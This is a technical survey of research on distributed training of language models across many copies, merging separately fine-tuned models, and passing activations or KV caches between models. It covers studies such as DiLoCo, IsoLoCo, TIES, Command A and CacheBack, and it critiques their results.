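Google's comparisons mostly used eight copies. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, went up to 128. They began by showing that DiLoCo's outer step has the same form as a standard method for model merging. That method, *task arithmetic*, starts from a shared model θ₀, subtracts it from each separately trained version, and adds a multiple of the differences back:

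θ_merged = θ₀ + λ · Σ (θₘ − θ₀)

Without momentum, DiLoCo's outer step is the same formula with λ = η/M, so DiLoCo amounts to model merging repeated every round. This match is algebraic and doesn't prove that training will converge on a good model. It no longer holds once momentum adds updates from earlier rounds.

The team then trained models with 178 million weights and measured their *loss* on text they had not seen. Loss is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The total text and computation stayed the same, so each of 128 copies read 1/128 of the text. Ordinary data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.881.

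| Copies | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

A loss of 2.881 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.6% for the correct token. With 128 copies, DiLoCo's probability fell to 3.5%. The model trained on just as much text, but learned much less from it because the work was split among so many copies.

IsoLoCo, the team's improved outer step, breaks each layer's average update into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so that a few don't dominate the rest. With eight copies of the model, it closed 88% of the gap between DiLoCo and data-parallel training, but with 128 copies it closed only 41%. With 64 copies of a 512-million-weight model, it closed 64%.

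These percentages may overstate how much better IsoLoCo is at pooling. It beat ordinary training even with a single copy, where there is nothing to pool, so part of its advantage comes from training models well. IsoLoCo's loss was 11% higher with 128 copies than with one. Google's team tried the merging method behind IsoLoCo in Decoupled DiLoCo, which exchanges a fragment at almost every step, and found that plain averaging worked better. IsoLoCo's benefit may therefore depend on the exchange schedule.

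With eight copies, lengthening the time between exchanges from 30 steps to 240 also raised the loss, from 2.950 to 3.008 for DiLoCo and from 2.889 to 2.991 for IsoLoCo. IsoLoCo's lead therefore shrank from 0.061 to 0.017. Equalising directions thus helped much more when there were many copies than when the copies had spent a long time apart.

In a simplified mathematical model that Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues use, the average squared distance between copies is at most 2α²σ²H, where α is the size of each local step, σ² is the noise in the gradients, and H is the number of local steps. Taking eight times as many steps raises this limit eightfold, even if every copy draws on the same data. But in their experiments, the distance between copies did not reliably predict how well training went. Two copies can differ in many weights that hardly affect their answers.

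### When copies see different data

Copies of a model that learn from separate experience usually train on different kinds of data. In federated averaging, this tends to move the copies towards different solutions between exchanges, a problem known as *client drift*.

Suppose copy A only sees single melons that sell for $3.40, while copy B only sees bags of three that sell for $9, or $3.00 a melon. A single network trained on both would learn a price of $3.04, close to copy B's, because an error in the price of one melon triples in a bag of three. If the copies train alone until they stop improving, they reach $3.40 and $3.00, which average to $3.20. More rounds of training and averaging don't help, because the copies reach the same two prices each time. The total squared error on the two sales is 0.40 at $3.20, compared with 0.144 at $3.04.

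Losses can be much larger in real networks. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), Hsu, Qi and Brown divided small photographs in ten categories among simulated devices, varying how evenly they split the categories. Accuracy fell as the devices' photographs became less alike. In the most uneven splits, plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding momentum to the averaged updates raised accuracy to 76.9%. The photographs and their distribution had not changed, so plain averaging had evidently lost much that the devices could have contributed.

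DiLoCo later used this kind of momentum. Researchers have also tried pulling each copy back towards a shared centre as it trains, adjusting for copies that take different numbers of steps, and exchanging updates more often. SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates how each copy's usual direction differs from the group's and corrects every local step for the difference. In the melon example, this correction would bring the shared price close to $3.04.

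Both copies were right about their own sales, and none of these remedies addresses that. The best network would output $3.40 for one melon and $9 for three, but a network with one weight can't represent both prices. A larger network could, if it learned in training to tell the two cases apart.

### Training over the public internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what appears to be the largest published training run over the public internet. Volunteers, each with at least eight high-end GPUs, together trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates with the others, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time.

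Since anyone with the hardware could join, the organisers needed to detect people who copied others' work. They applied each sampled update to the model and measured how much it improved predictions, both on the text assigned to the participant who sent it and on randomly chosen text. If it helped more with the random text, the participant lost points. The check relies on updates containing detectable information about the text used to compute them, even after compression.

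Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model alongside two earlier internet-trained models and two trained in conventional data centres. The benchmarks included MMLU, which consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge covers school science.

| Model | Training | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
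|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

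Covenant-72B roughly matches the data-centre models, but those models are old (Llama 2 dates from 2023). The models also differ in their training data, which Lidin and colleagues think explains most of the differences in scores. Better data could therefore have made up for performance lost by training over the internet. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B followed instructions better than K2 (64.7% against 45.5%) but did worse at school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%).

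In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's loss stayed close to that of a conventionally trained reference model, and the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre would have. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

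Agora split the model into seven sections, and each machine held only one, so no contributor ever had the complete model. The machines had to pass activations and gradients to one another to process any text. Several machines held each section and occasionally averaged a small part of its weights.

Both runs were small compared with those of leading developers. Twenty participants with eight GPUs each have 160 in total, whereas Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384.

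### How separate the copies were

Each participant's copy of Covenant-72B processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges of updates, and there were roughly 5,500 exchanges. A person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need about 660 hours to finish that much text, but it was only about a hundred-thousandth of the model's training data. Most of it was a random share of the same web text, so no copy could specialize.

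Copies in the DiLoCo experiments generally start with identical weights and learn to predict the same kind of text from the same source. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues state these conditions when they set up their method. The conditions make averaging much easier because the copies have little time to develop conflicting ways of representing what they know. Two copies would meet few of these conditions if one had spent a year working for a hospital and the other for a law firm.

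The usual measurements, loss and benchmark scores, also describe only the combined model, so a fact that one copy learned could disappear in the averaging without visibly affecting them. Researchers could test for this by training one copy on documents that no other copy sees, then asking the combined model about them after one exchange and again after a hundred.

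## Experiments on merging separately trained models

Model merging usually happens once, after training has finished, whereas copies trained with DiLoCo or federated averaging exchange updates as they learn. Developers start from a shared *base model* and *fine-tune* it, training it further on a narrower set of data. One team's version might learn medicine and another's law. Merging combines the versions' weights into one model of the same size. When researchers merge whatever versions are available, the result usually improves little on the base model or loses much of what the versions had learned. Developers can keep nearly all of that knowledge if they plan for merging from the start.

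### Why averaging can work

The average of two models lies halfway along the straight line between their weights. Researchers picture this line crossing a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. Two models are *linearly connected* if the loss along the line is never much higher than the loss of the worse model.

According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, versions fine-tuned from the same base often meet this condition. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so the versions stay in the same low-lying region. For a smooth landscape, Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage:

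loss at the midpoint − average loss of the two models ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights, ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between them, and K is an upper limit on how sharply the landscape curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage, though the actual damage may be much smaller.

Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with a ridge between them. One reason is that they can hold the same features in different positions, as copy A and the third fruit network do. Suppose a shopkeeper sells melons and pineapples in pairs, one of each, and wants to know how many fruits will be left over. In network A, neuron 1 subtracts the number of pineapples from the number of melons, and neuron 2 does the reverse. Each neuron passes on its result only if it is positive, and the network adds the two. Network B does the same with its neurons swapped.

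| | Neuron 1: melons | Neuron 1: pineapples | Neuron 2: melons | Neuron 2: pineapples | Answer for 5 melons and 2 pineapples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on every bag of fruit, but their average answers 0 every time.

A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Before averaging two networks, researchers can search for the order that best matches one network's neurons to the other's. The matched neurons may still produce activations of different typical sizes, which need a further correction. Fine-tuning from one base model mostly avoids the problem, because each neuron starts with the same function in every version and tends to keep it. All the merging experiments below rely on a shared base.

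### Task arithmetic, TIES and related methods

A *task vector* is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the base model's weights. Task arithmetic is a merging method that sets the merged weights to θ₀ + λ · Σ τᵢ, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and τᵢ is the task vector of version *i*. With *n* versions and λ = 1/*n*, the result is the plain average of the versions' weights. DiLoCo's outer step resembles this method. Subtracting a task vector can make a model worse at a skill that developers want to remove.

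Two versions may need the same weight to move in opposite directions, and adding their changes then cancels some of what each learned. Prateek Yadav and colleagues designed TIES in 2023 to reduce this interference. It has four steps:

1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
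3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

In this example with three weights, trimming keeps each version's two largest changes, and λ is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A's changes | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Version B's changes | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| A after trimming | +0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
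| B after trimming | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Sign of the total | + | + | + |
| TIES | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.25 |

The two versions change weight 1 in opposite directions. Plain averaging leaves it close to its starting value, which works well for neither. TIES applies version A's full change, which moves the weight in the wrong direction for version B. If both skills depend on that weight, no single value will work equally well for both.

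Other methods change different parts of this procedure. DARE drops a random share of each version's changes and scales up the rest, so if it drops 90%, it multiplies the remainder by ten. SLERP follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. Model Stock takes the plain average and moves it back towards the base, going further when the versions have moved in different directions. Iso-C and TSV-Merge, like IsoLoCo, adjust the independent directions within each layer's changes.

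### Merging whatever is available

People have published thousands of fine-tuned models, and merging would be a way to pool what they have learned with little computation. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested this with four base models of three to eight billion weights from the Llama and Qwen families. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, without trying to choose compatible ones. The versions of the smallest model include one for safety, one modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests, and one for evaluating offers on the TV show *Shark Tank*.

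For each base model, the team merged 15 random groups of two versions, 15 of four, and so on up to ten, as well as all 12 together. They compared six merging methods on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. One of these, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions in an update, so they added it to task arithmetic and to TIES. The table shows how many percentage points the merged models gained or lost relative to the base models' average of 55.3%.

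| Method | 2 versions | 6 versions | 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably gave more than negligible gains. It beat the base model in about half of the merges of two versions and in every merge of six or more. The gains were generally under one percentage point, though they reached 1.6 for the larger Llama model. The separate versions did worse, scoring 1.1 points below their own base on average, with only a quarter of them beating it.

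Hitit and colleagues also report that merging beat the best single version for three of the four base models. That comparison is unreliable because the scores they use for the best versions can't be right. In their results for the four-billion-weight Qwen model, nine of the 12 single versions score higher than the supposed best one. This problem doesn't affect their comparison of merged models with the base models.

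Task arithmetic did well because it kept the merged model close to the base, which is less encouraging for pooling knowledge. The team's software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of versions, so the method was a plain average. The task vectors were also nearly perpendicular to one another, like the copies' updates in Decoupled DiLoCo, so an average of 12 moved only about a twelfth of the way towards any one version. When the team turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as they increased λ.

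Hitit and colleagues see the gains as evidence that the versions held complementary knowledge. Averaging may instead have cancelled the damage that fine-tuning did to each version and kept a small improvement that many of them shared. The 16 tests can't show which explanation is right because they measure general ability, not whether the merged model could still evaluate a *Shark Tank* offer.

The team got better results when they chose versions with clear roles. For each Qwen model, they merged three mathematics versions and three medical versions, first all six together and then each subject separately. Most methods scored nearly the same either way, so adding a second subject did little harm. But the team compared only merged models, so the results don't show how much performance the original versions lost in merging.

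Simple methods also did best in a smaller study, *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025). Sigrist and Waldis merged an instruction-following Qwen model with seven billion weights and a version for mathematics or programming. The merged models mostly scored between the two models they were made from, and TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES did worst.

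### When merging fails badly

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a merged model keeps the skills of its parts in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned eight base models, the largest with 14 billion weights, to produce a specialist version of each for each of eight GLUE language tasks. The tasks include judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. For each base model, they merged all eight specialists using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. They then measured the percentage by which the merged model's score on each task fell below the specialist's.

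Average losses ranged from 13% to 66%, depending on the base model and the method. DARE gave the worst results, and the highest average loss with any other method was 34%. Losses also varied widely between tasks. After plain averaging, the 14-billion-weight model's score fell only from 97.1% to 95.1% on judging reviews, but from 88.7% to 62.4% on matching questions. On WNLI, a yes-or-no test about what pronouns refer to, it fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Without WNLI, the model's average loss would be just under 10% instead of 19%.

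The team then used 64 public adapters for another model, Mistral 7B, each trained on a different task. They drew 25 random groups of eight and merged each group. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original scores.

In both sets of tests, the losses depended far more on the tasks than on the merging method. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the specialists that would predict when merging fails. They merged all 28 pairs of the eight specialists made from a three-billion-weight Qwen model. For each pair, they measured how much the weight changes conflicted, for example how often training had moved the same weight in opposite directions. They also ran both models on the same small set of examples and measured the distance between their last-layer activations.

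The distance between activations reliably predicted the losses. For four of the five methods, all but DARE, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if there were no real connection. Conflicts between weights did not reliably predict the losses, which fits the finding that the distance between DiLoCo copies is a poor guide to how well training goes. A slight difference in a few weights can change how a model represents every sentence.

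The evidence is limited. The 28 pairs come from only eight specialists, and two of them, for WNLI and matching questions, had activations unlike most of the others, so they may account for much of the pattern. In a further test, the team replaced the task that had failed worst in one group with tasks whose activations were closer to the group's. The worst loss fell from 70.8% to less than 20%, but removing the worst failure would probably have reduced this loss however the team chose the replacements.

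### A limit on any merge

Cao and colleagues also prove that no merged model can stay close to specialists that represent the same inputs very differently. Let Δ² be the average squared distance between the activations of the two most different specialists. For any merged model, the average squared distance to at least one specialist is then

at least Δ² / 4

For example, suppose one specialist gives a neuron an activation of 2 for a certain sentence, and another gives it 6. The distance between them is 4, so Δ² is 16. The best compromise is an activation of 4, because any other value would be further from one of them. It is 2 away from each, so its squared distance from each is 4, a quarter of Δ².

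The paper's introduction gives a higher minimum, about Δ²/2 for models with many activations in a layer. But according to the proof, some weighted average of the specialists can achieve that distance, so it isn't a minimum. The figure also depends on the assumptions that every weighted average of the specialists has an equally low training loss and that activations mix in the same proportions as weights. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the experiments, where averages often did far worse than the specialists. The Δ²/4 limit needs neither assumption because it follows from the geometry of distances.

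The theorem's limit applies only to activations. A merged model could represent a sentence differently from both specialists and still answer correctly. The theorem therefore helps explain why distant activations might reduce a merged model's skill, but it doesn't prove that skill must drop by any minimum amount.

### Merges that work

Averaging is most dependable when the models have learned the same task from the same data. *Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere on a model with 111 billion weights, describes several merges of this kind. For programming, Cohere repeated the same training with different random choices and averaged the best two or three models. The averaged model was a better starting point for further training than the separate runs. For a multilingual version, averaging helped slightly after training on example answers, but not after training on people's preferences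 between answers. These merges mainly reduce the effects of chance, because all the runs use the same data.

Merging different skills works better with larger and more capable base models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM-2 with one to 64 billion weights on eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions. They merged two to eight versions at a time in 384 experiments. Half the experiments used ordinary base models, and half used models that had already learned to follow written instructions.

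Merging two versions of an ordinary eight-billion-weight model preserved 66% of the specialists' scores, while merging eight preserved only 39%. With instruction-following models of the same size, the figures were 91% and 86%. Larger models generally kept more of the specialists' performance, and at 64 billion weights the choice of merging method hardly mattered. Some of the instruction-following models' higher scores probably come from their existing ability to do similar tasks rather than from skills that survived merging.

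The merged models still tended to do worse than the specialists on the specialists' own tasks. But on kinds of task that none of the versions had been trained on, merges of more than six large instruction-following versions beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task together.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that larger models are easier to merge. With nine versions, the merged model's loss fell from 0.739 to 0.430 as the base model grew from half a billion to 32 billion weights. Larger models usually have a lower loss before merging, so only part of this drop comes from easier merging. Merging six versions gave about 90% of the benefit of adding versions.

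How long the versions were trained before merging also matters. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9% when their training went from 256 steps to 2,048, but merging the longer-trained specialists gave a model at least 2.4 points worse than merging the shorter-trained ones.

Reinforcement learning also seems to produce models that merge well. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for mathematics, programming, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking. They trained one set on example answers and another with reinforcement learning, then merged the models in pairs. When merged with TIES, the reinforcement-learning models lost 7% of their scores on average. The reported loss for the other set is 19%, but the paper's scores for the five tasks imply about 23%. The advantage appeared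 in models with 3, 8 and 24 billion weights.

This is partly because reinforcement learning changed the weights less. In mathematics, the task vector was 0.78 units long after reinforcement learning, compared with 6.5 after training on example answers. Smaller changes conflict less, but they may also contain less to share, since a pass-or-fail score supplies at most about one bit of information per attempt. Models that mostly learn to use abilities they already have should be easier to merge than models that have each learned many new facts.

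### How Cohere planned for merging

Cohere made its released model Command A by merging versions that separate teams had trained for programming, mathematics, safety, multilingual use and other skills. The company combined them by weighted averaging, first after training on example answers and again after training on preferences. The merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists on average, with the largest drop in programming. On most measures, it scored within 2.5% of the best specialist.

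Cohere took several steps to make its specialist models work well together when averaged. Every specialist started from the same model, which could already follow instructions and handle long texts. The developers left each specialist out of the merge in turn to find any that harmed the others. To prevent this harm, they trained every specialist on a small amount of data from the other specialists' subjects. Even small differences in how these shared examples were formatted could cause problems. The developers concluded that keeping the specialists consistent with one another mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

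The developers also searched for the best weight to give each specialist, checking the results on hundreds of measures. More complicated merging methods brought no significant improvement. Because they used test results to choose the merge, the 1.8% loss may be somewhat lower than it would be on new tests.

A small amount of training after the merge raised many scores to the specialists' level or above. According to Cohere, merging can combine the skills but leave their internal representations slightly misaligned, which a little training corrects. A longer round of training then improved the model's style and repaired other losses. Command A's win rate against GPT-4o on programming, as judged by humans, rose from 30.0% before this round to 46.8% after it. Much of that increase may have come from the new training itself, so the gain doesn't measure how much skill the merge had hidden.

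These precautions help explain why Cohere's losses were so much smaller than those in the other studies. The public versions that Hitit and colleagues used had no common plan, and Cao and colleagues trained each of their specialists on one narrow task. Both teams merged once and tested the result without further training, so some of the losses might have been easy to repair. Their largest models had 8 billion and 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many as the larger one. Repeated merging during training also lets copies adjust to each average before they move apart again. Merging versions of a model that have learned from different users would be harder, because developers could not choose what each version learned.

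## Experiments on passing activations instead of text

Latent communication passes on what a model has just read or worked out, whereas merging pools what models learned in training. In experiments, sending activations or a KV cache instead of text usually makes groups of models several times faster, because generating text is slow. Answers also improved in most of the experiments, but some of that improvement would have appeared whatever the message contained, and some probably comes from training the converter between the models.

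### What text leaves out

When models exchange text, the sender transmits only the tokens it chose, not the probabilities it gave the alternatives, and the receiver has to build its own internal state from the words. If the sender gives "Tuesday" a probability of 55% and "Thursday" 45%, the receiver may get only "Tuesday". A written summary of a long document also omits most of the detail.

One model can pass its activations to another without first turning them into text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a small trained adapter rescales the sender's last-layer activations, which are then fed into the receiver's input where the numbers for each word normally go. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li instead pause the receiver partway through its layers, combine its activation with one from the sender, and run the remaining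 layers. They report improvements over text of up to 27% on coordination games and reasoning tests, with less than a quarter of the computation.

*Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) measured how much of a model's internal state remains after a message is converted to text and back. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The conversion replaced 88% of the features with different ones. A simple classifier could identify a message's concept 99.4% of the time from the features, but only 80.4% of the time from the text.

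Wenzel had expected this loss to matter, reasoning that models may understand complex ideas better than they can express them. But on tasks about concepts in different languages, latent messages matched text but never beat it, and adding them to text didn't help. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely encode surface form, such as a sentence's wording, and that harder tasks are needed to find any practical advantage.

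### Messages between identical models

LatentMAS, which Jiaru Zou and colleagues introduced in 2025, passes entire KV caches between copies of one model:

1. The sender reads its instructions and documents, which fills its KV cache.
2. Instead of writing words, it feeds its last-layer activation back in as the next input, and repeats this for a set number of steps. Each step adds an entry to the cache.
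3. It sends the whole cache to the receiver.
4. The receiver puts this cache in front of its own and carries on from there.

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath et al., 2026) cites average gains over text of 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points for LatentMAS on reasoning and programming tests, where it also produced answers about four times faster.

The drawback of sending caches is their size. In the eight-billion-weight Qwen 3 model, each cached token takes up about 1.2 million bits, so 120,000 tokens of documents need almost 18 gigabytes. The cached tokens also fill the receiver's context window. When Rossi and colleagues sent full caches for documents of this length, the receiver never had enough room left to answer.

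Their own method, CacheBack, sends only the parts the receiver needs. Once the sender has finished its latent steps, the receiver gives it a query, which in these experiments is simply the question. The sender runs the query against its cache and gives each position a score:

score = Q × C²

Q is the average attention from the query's tokens to the position, and C is larger when most of that attention comes from a few tokens. In a question about the highest points of American states, a sentence giving Denali's height might attract strong attention only from the word "elevation", and a plain average would dilute that attention. The sender then passes on the highest-scoring positions, up to a fixed limit, each as a single vector one-eighteenth the size of the position's keys and values. The receiver processes these vectors much as it would text.

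Rossi and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from FanOutQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Three copies of a model read different articles and reported to a fourth, which answered the question. In the text version, the three copies also saw the question and wrote their reports to address it. An answer counted as correct only if it included every required fact.

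| Model | Share of positions sent | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: CacheBack | Median time: text | Median time: CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1/4 | 40.7% | 55.3% | 612 s | 192 s |
| Ministral 3 14B | 1/32 | 38.7% | 59.3% | 1,537 s | 193 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1/4 | 52.0% | 59.3% | 603 s | 201 s |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 1/8 | 38.7% | 50.0% | 131 s | 102 s |

CacheBack gained 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points and was 1.3 to 8 times faster. The times are long because the team submitted all 50 questions at once, so slow report-writing also kept other questions waiting. With Gemma and Nemotron, smaller models exchanging text were faster still, but much less accurate.

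CacheBack also did well when four copies of a model read successive parts of a long document, each passing a message to the next. Qwen's accuracy was 54.0% with CacheBack and 39.3% with text, and it answered 3.7 times faster with CacheBack. The team used only the easier questions for this test, partly because many text messages had hit their length limit in an earlier run.

The receiver's query clearly affects accuracy. Replacing it with "Why was Le Chaton Fat denied a small-business loan?" lowered Qwen's accuracy on FanOutQA from 46% to 23%, with one position in 16 sent. The size of the gain over text is less certain, because the table shows each model's most accurate CacheBack setting, chosen on the same 50 questions used to report its accuracy.

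It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from activations. Rossi and colleagues note that the sender could replace the vectors for source text with plain token numbers, making the message another 75 times smaller. This suggests that most of a CacheBack message is in effect excerpts from the articles, which the receiver reads. So the comparison may mainly show that quoting the right passages is faster and more reliable than writing a report about them. Testing a text version in which the sender copied the same passages would settle this.

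### Messages between different models

Between different models, a converter has to handle differences in the number of layers and attention heads as well as in what the numbers mean. Cache-to-Cache, which Tianyu Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one while leaving both models unchanged. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, describe how it works:

1. Both models read the same text, and the converter pairs up their tokens and layers.
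2. For each token and layer, it joins the sender's keys to the receiver's and mixes them in a small network.
3. The network produces a change to the receiver's keys and a weight for each attention head that sets how strongly to apply it. A second network does the same for the values.
4. A learned switch in each layer turns the changes on or off.
5. The receiver adds the changes to its own cache and answers.

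For a sender with half a billion weights and a slightly larger receiver, Cache-to-Cache's converter takes up 956 megabytes and has almost as many weights as the sender. Latent Cache Flow shrinks the converter by processing keys and values together and compressing them to 128 numbers per token before expanding them. With only the nine most useful of its 28 layers, this smaller converter takes up 13 megabytes. It raised the receiver's average score across four multiple-choice tests from 23.6% to 31.3%, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache.

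Both designs require the two models to read the same text, so they are of little use when one model has information the other lacks. A second version of Latent Cache Flow removes this requirement. It divides the sender's text into sections, condenses the cache for each section into one key and one value per attention head, and combines the results into a single summary. The receiver gets the same summary at every position in its own text. The summary is only as large as the cache for one token, regardless of the length of the sender's text.

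The developers tested this version on 5,899 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They gave one of these paragraphs to the sender and the other to the receiver, and added four irrelevant paragraphs to each. Answers exactly matched the reference 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% when the sender wrote up to 200 tokens. The receiver produced its first token after 48 milliseconds instead of 410, which is the 8.5-fold speedup the paper claims. The time to a complete answer fell about fivefold, from 502 milliseconds to 94.

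A receiver that read all ten paragraphs itself scored only 16.8%. The sender had only those same paragraphs to draw on, so the higher scores must partly reflect something other than the information it passed on. One likely reason is that the converter had trained on about 70,000 questions from the same dataset and could have learned what the dataset's answers look like. The developers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the transferred information from the effect of this kind of tuning. They also note that both models in this test were copies of the same 0.6-billion-weight model, and that they haven't yet tested longer documents, more varied roles or conversations with several turns.

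### A passage with the answer blanked out

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) directly tested whether one copy of a model can pass a fact to another. One copy of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model read a short passage containing the answer to a question. A second copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out, then had to answer the question with help from the first copy's internal state. The table gives the share of 200 questions the second copy answered correctly.

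| What the receiver had | Score |
|---|---|
| Blanked passage only (the floor) | 0.18 |
| Full passage (the ceiling) | 0.665 |
| Keys swapped for the closest available substitutes | 0.000 |
| Other copy's cache added, no training | 0.555 |
| Other copy's cache added, adapter trained | 0.695 |
| The same, but the other copy had also read the blanked passage | 0.200 |
| Cache from a different model family added, best adapter | 0.080 |

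Adding the other copy's cache alongside the receiver's own gave a score of 0.695, six questions above the ceiling, a difference that could be due to chance. The receiver did about as well as if it had read the passage, but the experiment gives no sign that a cache is better than the text it came from. The answers were at most four words long and appeared word for word in the passage, so the test doesn't show whether a cache can pass on an argument or a conclusion.

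The team replaced the receiver's keys for the full passage with the most similar keys the receiver had produced while reading other texts. The receiver did worse than it would have by guessing from the blanked passage. When the team put back the exact keys, the score returned to 0.665. Identical copies that read identical text can therefore swap caches safely, but approximate keys don't work, even if they come from the same model.

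### Why attention is so sensitive

The reason lies in how a model uses its cache. For each token it processes, an attention head computes a *query*, a list of numbers describing what to look for. It compares the query with every stored key and uses the results to average the values:

Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q · K / √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V are the keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. A key with score *s* gets a weight proportional to e^*s*, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in weight.

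Suppose the query is (0, 5), the right token has the key (10, 1), and a wrong one has (10, 0.8). Leaving out the division by √d, their scores are 5 and 4, and the right token gets 73% of the weight. If the right token's key changes to (10, 0.6), it still points in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means an identical direction. But its score drops to 3, so it gets only 27% of the weight, and the head mostly retrieves the wrong value.

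Adding a cache avoids this problem because it leaves the receiver's own keys unchanged. Attention scores the other copy's keys alongside them, and a query from the same model can match the useful ones. Queries and keys from different model families have no common format, so their scores are close to arbitrary. Foreign keys can then draw attention weight away from the receiver's own text, which would explain why adding a foreign cache without an adapter scored 0.010, well below the floor.

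Activations enter the calculation before the softmax and tolerate much larger errors than keys do. Deng and colleagues found that activations still worked at a cosine similarity of 0.90, whereas keys already failed at about 0.995. Overwriting the receiver's activations worked better than adding to them. These results suggest that the choice of what to send and the choice of how to insert it depend on each other, although Liu's survey had concluded that designers can make them largely independently.

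The paper overstates how well overwriting activations works. It reports a score of 0.742, equal to the ceiling in that test, but this score covers only questions the receiver could answer when it read the full passage. Across all 120 questions, overwriting at the same layer scored 0.567, about two-thirds of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The team also specified exactly where the blank was and which layer to change.

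### Crossing model families

Even versions of the same model may be too different to share a cache. Deng and colleagues trained one adapter on the receiver's own caches, then used it with three other versions of the same model. The receiver had to find the answer in one of four caches. It scored 0.550 with caches from a version trained to follow instructions, the same as with its own caches. It scored only 0.130 with caches from a version specialised for programming and 0.100 with caches from one specialised for mathematics.

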